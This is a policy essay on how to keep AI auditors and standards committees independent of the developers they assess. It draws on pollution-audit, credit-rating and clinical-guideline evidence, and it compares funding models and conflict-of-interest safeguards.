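1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, about $900, which covered the work and left a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks.
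4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

The engineers also checked some plants that still hired their own auditors. Auditors there reported that only 7% of readings for particles in smoke were above the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. Almost three quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

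The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly in waste water. This estimate shrinks by a third to a half when Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties if audited honestly. When the regulator acted on a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings just above the limit. An honest AI audit would probably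 change a developer's behaviour less if nobody could penalise it for failing, as under the White House accord.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the new system's parts, because every plant in that system got all of them together. There is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, since the pollution they reported jumped when the bonuses began. But the bonuses began for all of these plants at once, so something else might have caused the jump.

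The parts probably also depended on each other. If the fund had paid more without checking the readings, auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing figures. A reputation for leniency would still have helped auditors win business if engineers had checked the readings but plants had continued to choose their auditors.

In the earlier example, Larkfield, the invented firm that both audits and advises AI developers, stood to gain $1.8 million by slanting an audit and faced an expected penalty of $1 million. The table shows how different reforms would change that calculation.

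| Reform | Expected gain from shading | Expected penalty | Does shading pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.8 million | $1 million | Yes |
| A central body assigns and pays auditors, but Larkfield still advises the client | $1.5 million | $1 million | Yes |
| A central body assigns and pays auditors, and Larkfield may not advise the client | Nothing | $1 million | No |
| The client still chooses and pays, but repeat tests raise the chance of detection from 5% to 20% | $1.8 million | $4 million | No |

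A central fund would help little here if the client could still reward Larkfield with advisory work. Repeat tests look very effective, but they are easier to do for smoke than for AI. Two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney. Judging whether a model would try to escape human control is harder, and honest evaluators may disagree. An AI regulator could start by repeating the tests that software runs and scores, because they depend least on judgement.

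The experiment also leaves open whether a permanent body would resist pressure as well as the researchers did. The researchers assigned the auditors and raised the money themselves, and the plants had only two years to find a way round the new system. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Around 30% of the plants filed no audit report in a given year, and the new system did not clearly change that.

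### When auditors compete for customers

Car owners in New York State choose who tests their vehicle's emissions, usually a garage that also does repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 stations. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Each additional competitor made stations more lenient, up to about the sixth. New stations were especially lenient when they faced competition.

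Drivers may choose where to live and garages may choose where to open, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. But Bennett and colleagues found that competition had a larger effect on the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, as we would expect if garages were cheating. The garages also had a motive much like Larkfield's, because an easy pass could win them repair work worth far more than the test.

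Large clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to look for child labour, blocked fire exits and other violations at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits that one large firm conducted in 66 countries. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did. They also reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before.

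Who conducted the audit mattered about as much as who paid for it. Teams with both men and women reported 7% more violations than all-male teams, and teams with more training also reported more. Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain these results. But nobody assigned the payer at random, and auditors may report more or fewer violations than exist.

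Who paid the auditor made much less difference than the Gujarat reform did, possibly because the brands usually decided which factories to audit even when the factories paid. The Gujarat reform also added repeat tests and took the choice of auditor away from the plants. We therefore shouldn't expect false reports to fall by 80% if the only change is who pays the AI auditor.

Auditors' familiarity with their clients is a harder problem in AI. An auditor needs time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this learning is expensive. But the factory audits suggest that returning auditors miss or excuse more problems. An audit firm could keep the same AI developer as a client for several years but replace part of its team each year.

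### Why the United States never assigned credit raters

The US Congress nearly took the choice of rating agency away from issuers. In May 2010 the Senate passed an amendment by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker that would have had a board assign agencies to rate new structured securities, such as those backed by mortgages. The final Dodd-Frank Act required a study first. *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* (U.S. Code, 2014) gave the SEC two years to report on how to set and pay the fees, constitutional problems, and whether an assignment system would create moral hazard. For example, investors might be less careful if they thought the government stood behind an assigned rating.

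The SEC then had to create an assignment system, but only as it judged "necessary or appropriate". It could also choose an alternative that it thought would serve investors better. Congress set no deadline for creating the system, although it did set one for the study.

The SEC's staff published the study in December 2012, about five months late. According to the law firm Orrick, it weighed three options: assigning agencies, changing an existing programme that lets agencies see an issuer's data even if the issuer has not hired them, and paying agencies differently. The staff did not choose between them and recommended a roundtable. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that some investors and rating services supported assignment but most market participants opposed it.

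The SEC therefore never found that assignment would fail. *Bond Rating Agencies* (2021), a memo by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee, noted that the SEC had taken no action on issuer payment since 2013. In June 2023, an SEC commissioner said in the *Statement on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M* that new rules on the subject were still on the agency's agenda.

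Opponents reasonably argued that every way of paying agencies "brings with it its own set of conflicts", as another commissioner, Hester Peirce, told an advisory committee in 2020 (Structured Finance Association, *SFA Overview of FIMSAC Credit Ratings Subcommittee Meeting*, 2020). That is a reason to compare the conflicts, which a trial on a small share of new securities could have done. A legislature that wants to assign AI auditors should set a date for assignment to begin unless the regulator has adopted something better by then.

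### Five proposals for AI

The table compares the main proposals for making AI auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

| Proposal | Who chooses the auditor | Who can still exert pressure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers, by withholding money or access | Perhaps $10–50 million a year from each large developer |
| Licensed private regulators | Usually the developer | Developers, by moving to a competitor | Fees, plus public supervision of the regulators |
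| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | Developers, by moving to a less demanding insurer | Premiums, which must cover audits and possible claims |
| Donations | The evaluator, if the developer agrees | Donors, and developers through access | Money that donors could have given to other causes |
| Government audits | The government | Politicians, and developers through lobbying and job offers | Taxes or compulsory fees, and scarce expert staff |

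**A pooled fund** comes closest to the Gujarat reform. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each large developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and an independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would move to a different developer after a set period and have a protected way to report interference. Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, which assesses models and could therefore benefit from such a fund.

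A developer that disliked a report could stop contributing to the fund. If six developers paid equal shares, the fund would lose a sixth of its income, but the assessor that wrote the report would lose much less than if that developer had been its direct client. The developers could do more harm by acting together. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to recruit the founding members and provide the initial funding, so the companies would have considerable influence over the fund's rules. A compulsory fee, like the one that funds the American audit board, would stop developers from threatening to leave. The fund would also need repeat tests, which the proposal does not clearly include.

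**Licensed private regulators** would compete for developers' business under a model that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed. The government would set the safety outcomes, and the regulators would work out how to achieve them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law & AI republished, describes how the idea is spreading. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026 to succeed the draft Great American AI Act, would keep the draft's requirement that the largest developers hire licensed verifiers. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme in which the state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court.

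Competition could produce better and more up-to-date rules, as supporters expect, if developers wanted the most reliable regulator. But New York also licensed its testing stations, and competition made them more lenient. Connecticut's limit of five would not prevent this, since even a few competitors had an effect in New York. A government could revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients caused too many accidents, but serious AI accidents may be too rare to show which regulators are lax. It could instead assign developers to regulators, though the regulators would then have less reason to compete on quality.

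AI Frontiers proposes compulsory insurance as an alternative. Insurers would stake their own capital on their judgement of a model's risks. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) adds that insurers benefit from making their customers safer, because lower risks let them charge less and pay fewer claims. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and monitor how people drive.

As with AIUC, the strength of this incentive depends on how much the insurer could lose. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, the insurer would pay at most $1 billion, and a $2 million audit would lead to changes that halve the risk. The audit would reduce the expected damage by $50 million a year but save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer would not pay for it. Raising the $1 billion limit would help, but few insurers could afford to cover $100 billion.

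Some insurers don't want to cover AI at all. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that insurers cannot see whether customers really have the safeguards they claim. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to check this. Compulsory insurance would therefore still need auditors, but the insurer would hire them.

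Trout (2024) proposes that the government provide the insurance itself and charge developers according to their risk. The government could pay for much larger disasters than a private insurer could, but developers would have a strong reason to lobby for lower charges. Even a government could not pay for a catastrophe that threatened human survival, as Trout concedes, so no insurer has enough to lose from such risks.

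Donations already pay for much of the independent work on AI audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported in January that AVERI, Miles Brundage's non-profit, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. That is about $460,000 per employee per year. AVERI mainly aims to promote audits, so auditing every large developer would cost far more.

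AVERI's donors include the insurer AIUC and Fathom, the sponsor of California's SB 813. Both have an interest in how AI audits develop, but there is no evidence that either has influenced AVERI's work. Other donors work or used to work for AI companies and may own shares in them. Brundage told Fortune that these donors "would love to see more accountability". That is plausible, since someone who wanted weak audits would have little reason to fund a group that campaigns for strong ones.

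The larger danger may be that donations fall just when the public most needs an independent investigation. If much of a donor's wealth is in AI shares, a serious accident could reduce the value of those shares and leave less money for evaluators. Evaluators could protect themselves by keeping a year or two of spending in reserve and asking donors to pay in advance.

**Government audits** remove the client, but public inspectors are not always better than private auditors. Gujarat's High Court introduced private auditors because government inspections had failed to control pollution. The state's regulator had about 20,000 plants to monitor. There are far fewer frontier AI developers, so inspecting all of them is much more realistic, if the government can hire enough experts.

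A compulsory pooled fund with repeat tests seems the best of these options for routine audits, combined with government testing for the most dangerous abilities. This kind of fund has the most direct experimental support and would cost little compared with what developers spend on their models. But it would work only if auditors could not sell advice to the developers they were assigned to audit.

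### A truthful audit against a weak standard

None of this would stop an adviser from weakening the standard. The experiment in Gujarat did not change the legal pollution limits. If the plants had persuaded the government to double the limit for particles in smoke, auditors under the new system would have truthfully reported that many more plants complied, and the engineers would have confirmed those reports. Likewise, a fund that chose AI auditors at random would not change Larkfield's lenient 90% threshold for blocking hacking requests.

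Compulsory insurance is a partial exception, because an insurer with enough money at risk could demand more than the standard does. Licensed private regulators could make the problem worse, because they would write the detailed rules while depending on developers for business. Auditors could publish the percentage of requests a model blocked, not only whether it passed, as Gujarat's auditors reported actual pollution levels. Other experts could then apply a stricter threshold, though they could not correct a badly chosen test.

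Koivula and Tlaie would have their fund define a set of approved methods, with advice from industry, academics and non-profits. Larkfield could give that advice and then apply to the fund to work as an assessor, so the fund would need a rule on whether advisers may also be paid as assessors.

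## Do disclosure, recusal and separation of roles work?

A drafting committee needs its own safeguards, no matter who pays the auditor. Most committees begin with disclosure because it takes little effort and lets every expert keep taking part. Some also limit who may lead or vote. Laws and professional rules sometimes go further, requiring people to wait between jobs or firms to keep their businesses separate.

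### Disclosure can make advice worse

In theory, people who know about an adviser's conflict of interest can discount the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with 147 students in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Some students guessed how much money was in jars of coins after seeing each jar briefly from a distance, and they earned more for accurate guesses. The others acted as advisers, who examined each jar closely and sent the guessers a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. The rest earned more when it was too high, and some of their guessers saw a note in bold type disclosing this.

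| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error in guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. It raised the average advice by $4, but listeners increased the gap between the advice and their own guesses by only about $2.50, which was too little to offset the change. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt less guilty once the listener "had been warned", and that they also exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected.

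The students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes came closer to the truth. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a second experiment designed to avoid this problem. 261 people took part in estimating the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict suggested about $236,000 when the conflict was hidden and $255,000 when they had to disclose it.

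Even an explicit warning may not cancel the effect of hearing a number. In another experiment in the dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was far too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answer up or down. The suggestions still moved their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. If Larkfield's director opens a meeting by proposing a 90% threshold, the committee may settle near 90% even if everyone knows what Larkfield's clients can achieve. The chair could ask members without ties to write down their own figures before hearing the proposal.

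### When disclosure helps

Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, confirmed that disclosure backfired when advisers had no choice about the conflict. They then let 101 advisers choose between being paid when their listeners guessed accurately and being paid when their listeners guessed high, which created a conflict of interest. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflicted payment. When they had to disclose their choice, only 33% did, and the share of listeners who guessed accurately rose from 14% to 35%. In a further experiment with 248 university alumni as advisers, compulsory disclosure cut the share who accepted the conflict from 39% to 16%.

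Disclosure may do more to reduce conflicts over consulting fees than conflicts over access to models. Larkfield can turn down an advisory contract that would look bad in an audit report, but an evaluator cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation. A standards body should ask for declarations before it appoints anyone, while candidates can still end a relationship that creates a conflict.

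In other experiments, disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect, when listeners could punish them, or when professional norms told them to put clients first. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) object that these experiments made deliberate lying unrealistically easy to spot. In one, advisers knew the narrow range that contained the true value, and listeners could later see when the advice had fallen outside it. Real advisers often believe their own biased advice, and outsiders can rarely prove the bias.

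Cain co-wrote the original study and has an intellectual stake in defending it, but this distinction is useful for AI. Disclosure should work better for automated tests that another team can repeat than for findings that rest on judgement.

Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also found that compulsory disclosure could make advice worse, and they suggest it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. That suggestion probably doesn't apply to AI audits, because auditors compete for developers' business while the public relies on their reports.

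Disclosure can also pressure people to accept an adviser's advice, because rejecting it after the adviser has admitted a conflict may look like an accusation of dishonesty. Cain and Banker review experiments in which people felt this pressure, which eased when they could reject the advice privately. Readers of a published audit can ignore it without offending anyone, but committee members have to disagree with a colleague in person, so a private first vote would help.

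These safeguards don't work if people hide their ties. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2019 review that found undisclosed financial conflicts among 32% of guideline authors. In *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines*, Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues (2013) could check Danish authors' declarations because Denmark's medicines authority publishes a list of ties. They found that 135 of 254 authors had conflicts, and that these authors had worked on 43 of the 45 guidelines. AI standards committees have no such list, but developers could supply one by publishing whom they pay for safety advice.

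### Do experts with ties write friendlier rules?

Clinical guidelines offer the nearest evidence on drafting panels, because many of the doctors who write them also consult for drug companies. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies of whether experts with industry ties were more likely to favour a drug or device. In the table, a ratio of 1 means ties made no difference.

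| What the studies compared | Sample | Ratio, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines with and without financial ties | 86 guidelines | 1.26 (0.93 to 1.69) |
| Advisory committees with and without members who had financial ties | 629 reports | 1.20 (0.99 to 1.45) |
| Individual committee members' votes | 17,816 votes | 1.14 (1.07 to 1.21) |
| Breast-screening guidelines with and without a radiologist as an author | 12 guidelines | 2.10 (0.92 to 4.77) |

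Only the result for individual votes is clearly more than chance. If half the members without ties voted for a drug, a ratio of 1.14 would mean that 57% of those with ties did. On a committee of fifteen with seven such members, this would add about half a vote on average, which would matter only in a close vote.

The true effect could be smaller or larger. Fifteen of the 21 studies did not adequately rule out other explanations, such as differences between the drugs that the panels considered. However, eleven counted only disclosed ties, which could hide part of the effect. Nejstgaard and colleagues found no difference between panels where most members had ties and panels where a minority did, but they had little data on this and none on whether a chair's ties matter more.

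The result for radiologists is very uncertain, but it fits other evidence about professional interests. The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) describes a review of 22 studies in which doctors who performed a procedure tended to consider it appropriate in more situations. Panels drawn from several disciplines were generally more cautious. AI auditors could similarly overestimate how often developers need audits, even if no developer pays them for advice.

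### Limits on members, chairs and votes

The Institute recommends that guideline panels exclude people with conflicts where possible. If a panel cannot work without them, they should be a minority and none should chair it. Members should sell investments the guideline could affect and leave the advisory boards of companies with an interest in it. An expert with rare knowledge and a conflict can still advise the panel or review its draft. Under these rules, Larkfield's director could explain to an AI committee how hacking tests fail, but would not normally be a member when it chose a threshold.

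Organisations often break their own limits on conflicts of interest. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* identified 41 organisations that said most panel members must be free of conflicts. Of these, 25 had issued a guideline in which most members disclosed financial ties to biomedical companies. An AI standards body should publish how many members of each committee have conflicts, so that outsiders can check whether it has kept to its limit.

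The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have unusually detailed conflict-of-interest rules. Their *Relationships with Industry and Other Entities* (2025) bars company employees and directors from serving on writing committees and requires at least 51% of members to have no relevant ties. Members may not take on new relevant ties before publication, and staff check for them every 90 days. By contrast, *Diagnosis and Management of Infectious Encephalitis in Adults*, a European guideline, collected its panel's declarations in 2020 and updated them in 2025, when the draft was submitted. In AI, a panel member could advise several developers between checks that far apart.

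The American associations have become more lenient about chairs. In 2008 they required a chair to have no conflicts, but a chair may now have a relevant tie if it is not "significant". A tie is significant if, for example, the person owns $5,000 of a company's shares or receives more than 5% of their income from it. The associations also look back only six months before a committee's first meeting, although AHA/ACC's *Relationships with Industry and Other Entities* (2021) set a 12-month period for documents called scientific statements. Six months would be too short for AI, because someone who designed a developer's tests seven months earlier would count as having no tie but would still be judging their own work.

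Only modest direct evidence supports the heart associations' rule that members with relevant ties may discuss a recommendation but not vote on it. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, whose members often disclosed conflicts but rarely recused themselves. When the researchers recalculated the votes without those members, most became less favourable to the drug, but the majority position did not change at any meeting.

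Barring someone from voting also leaves them free to persuade the other members. A heart specialist paid by one drug company can abstain on that drug and vote on the rest of the guideline. Recusal is harder in AI because a frontier safety standard may apply to only a handful of developers. Larkfield's clients would have an interest in nearly every clause, so its director could hardly vote on anything. It would be simpler to make the director a consultant to the committee.

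A high voting threshold makes it harder for a few members to push through a bad clause. The *2026 Methodology Manual and Policies of the ACC/AHA Joint Committee* (Otto, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the heart associations have raised the support a recommendation needs from over 51% to over 75%. But the higher threshold can also protect a lenient clause, because five members of a 20-person committee could now block a stricter replacement. An AI committee that adopts a high threshold should therefore bar members with ties from voting.

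Panels can also decide who handles the evidence. The American College of Chest Physicians has had clinical experts who may have ties work with methodologists, such as statisticians, who have no conflicts. The methodologists have the final say on how the evidence is summarized and rated. The encephalitis panel did not let members assess the quality of studies they had written. An AI committee could likewise stop Larkfield's staff from assessing the evidence for its test, and would lose almost no expertise by doing so.

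Someone other than the member should decide when that member must be recused. In a survey cited by the Institute of Medicine, 7% of guideline authors thought their own ties to industry had affected their recommendations, while nearly 20% thought their co-authors' recommendations were subject to industry influence.

Recusal can resolve an auditor's personal conflict of interest, but not one that the whole firm shares. If an auditor's spouse works for the developer, a colleague can take over. If Larkfield earns $5 million from advising a developer, any replacement from the firm has the same reason to keep the client happy.

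### Do future jobs soften judgement?

A cooling-off period makes people wait before joining a company they have judged, so that a job there is less tempting as a reward for leniency. The evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of such jobs affects judgement.

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other likely employers. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) studied credit rating analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. Before they moved, these analysts rated their future employers more generously than other agencies did. They did not inflate the ratings of the other companies they covered, which makes general leniency a less likely explanation.

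Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) studied 336 SEC lawyers and 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. They found that lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher, perhaps because success in court made them more attractive to employers. They also found signs of leniency in some smaller groups.

Much of the difference may come from who does the hiring. The analysts were rating their future employers, which gained directly from a generous rating. A law firm that hires an SEC lawyer may have had no part in that lawyer's earlier cases, and wants someone who knows how the SEC litigates. None of these studies assigned future jobs at random, so other differences between the professions may also matter.

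An AI evaluator who hopes to join the developer under test is in a similar position to the rating analyst, but one who hopes to join another evaluation organization may benefit from a reputation for finding faults. A cooling-off rule should therefore cover only jobs with companies the person has evaluated. Even this could deter applicants, because someone who worked on METR's report on four frontier developers would have to wait before joining any of the four, and there are few comparable employers.

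A less burdensome safeguard is to review a person's recent work after they leave. American law requires rating agencies to do this when an analyst joins a company they helped rate in the previous year. An AI evaluator could do the same and publish any correction. This would make it riskier to write a lenient report, though it would not prevent one.

Drafters could be required to wait before selling audits against a standard they helped write. A one-year wait would reduce Larkfield's profit from a clause that favours its own services. But AI tests go out of date quickly, so the wait could keep the people who best understand a test from using it for much of its useful life.

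### What internal walls can stop

Large firms often prefer to keep both businesses but separate them internally. Investment banks are the best-known example. By the end of the 1990s, according to Cain, their analysts recommended buying shares about 50 times as often as selling them. The banks were also seeking business from many of the companies their analysts rated. Less than a month before Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated its shares a "buy" or "strong buy".

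In a 2003 settlement with regulators, large American banks agreed to separate research from investment banking. For example, bankers could no longer influence analysts' pay. Ohad Kadan, Leonardo Madureira and colleagues (2009) found that after the settlement, analysts whose bank had business ties to a company were no more likely than others to issue optimistic recommendations about it, but they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. Related rules took effect at about the same time, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the separation.

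That lasting reluctance is a bad sign for audits, whose main purpose is to report problems. The Indian rating agencies also gave higher ratings to companies that bought advice, even though separate subsidiaries sold it. Separating auditors from consultants can stop a sales manager from setting an auditor's bonus, and can keep a client's secrets from colleagues who work for its competitors. But the auditors will still know that their firm sells advice, and separation won't help them notice a flaw in methods they share with the consultants.

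Walls are even less useful for drafting. A director who has spent years advising developers cannot forget those developers' interests when drafting a standard. Larkfield could take the director off client work while the committee sits and guarantee their salary, but the firm would still own the business that gains from the clause.

### Open drafting and balanced committees

Open drafting lets outsiders find a bad clause before it takes effect. A committee can publish its drafts, answer comments, and record how members voted and why. In the example of the 90% threshold, outsiders would learn that Larkfield's director had proposed it and that the best evidence supported 99%.

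There is little direct evidence that transparency improves standards. The Institute of Medicine found no research comparing ways of making guideline panels transparent, and noted that members also need to speak frankly. A committee could publish its votes and reasons without publishing every remark. It could also hold a private first vote to reduce social pressure, then record the final vote.

Public comment can also favour those who can afford to take part. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 American federal rules and almost 1,700 comments on them. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction businesses had asked for, but did not do the same for other commenters. Businesses may have made better arguments, but a committee should not assume that an open consultation is balanced. The committee could pay independent experts to review drafts for groups without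 technical staff.

OMB Circular A-119, a White House budget office policy revised in 2016, directs US federal agencies to use private consensus standards where practical instead of writing their own. The bodies that write those standards should be open and balanced, with no single interest dominating, and should follow due process and hear appeals. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits many of these bodies, has traditionally considered a safety standards committee balanced if no category of interest holds more than a third of the seats.

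That test could easily miss the problem in AI. Suppose a committee of fifteen has five developers, five advisers and auditors, and five academics and public representatives. Each group holds a third of the seats, but ten members may depend on developers for their income. An AI committee should classify members by who pays them as well as by profession.

Committees also need a way to correct old mistakes. The heart associations' 2026 manual adds a formal process for monitoring guidelines after publication and deciding when to revise them. The chair of the committee that oversees the guidelines serves a single two-year term, and most other members may serve no more than four years in a row. An AI standards body could go further by having people who did not write the first version lead the revision. They would be less likely to defend a threshold out of pride, though they would need the original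 drafters' published reasons to avoid removing something useful.

### A separate board for AI audit standards

In 2024, Manheim and colleagues proposed a standing board that would continuously revise the standards. It would combine broad principles with some minimum rules and explain how they apply to new cases, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American company accounts. Developers, auditors, regulators and the public, including people whom AI systems might harm, would take part. Manheim and colleagues also want developers' confidentiality agreements with auditors to be public, so that readers know what an auditor may not say.

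They concede that the board would not by itself solve regulatory capture. Larkfield's director would even be a natural member, since they describe the members as people "actively building auditing systems and performing audits". Relying on principles adds to the risk. A principle such as "test for dangerous abilities thoroughly" can be applied to new models, but it gives a conflicted auditor more discretion than a fixed test would.

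FASB requires its members to work full time and cut their ties with previous employers. An AI standards board could adopt the same rule for its voting members and consult practising auditors and developers separately. The board would lose some current knowledge, because a member who left a developer three years ago may never have worked with the newest models. Temporary staff from industry could supply that knowledge, provided they had no vote and did not assess their employers' methods.

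The table rates the evidence on these safeguards and two others: central payment of auditors and a ban on advising audit clients. "Strong" means a randomised trial in a real workplace, "moderate" means laboratory experiments or careful comparisons of real decisions, and "weak" means mainly loose correlations, precedent or expert opinion.

| Safeguard | Strength of evidence | Role it protects | Cost in lost expertise |
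|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Moderate, but mixed; it helps most when people can avoid the tie | Drafting and auditing, both only partly | Very low |
| Recusal | Weak | Drafting; auditing only where the tie is personal | Low if the person can still advise |
| Limits on conflicted members and chairs | Weak | Drafting | Moderate |
| Cooling-off periods | Moderate that future jobs can bias judgement, but mixed; weak on whether waiting helps | Mainly auditing | High in a small field |
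| Internal walls | Moderate, but mixed | Auditing, partly | Very low |
| Open drafting and outside revision | Weak | Drafting | Low |
| Separate standards board | Weak; accounting offers a precedent | Drafting | Moderate |
| Ban on advising audit clients | Moderate, but mixed | Auditing | Moderate |
| Central payment with repeat tests | Strong, but from pollution audits | Auditing | Low |
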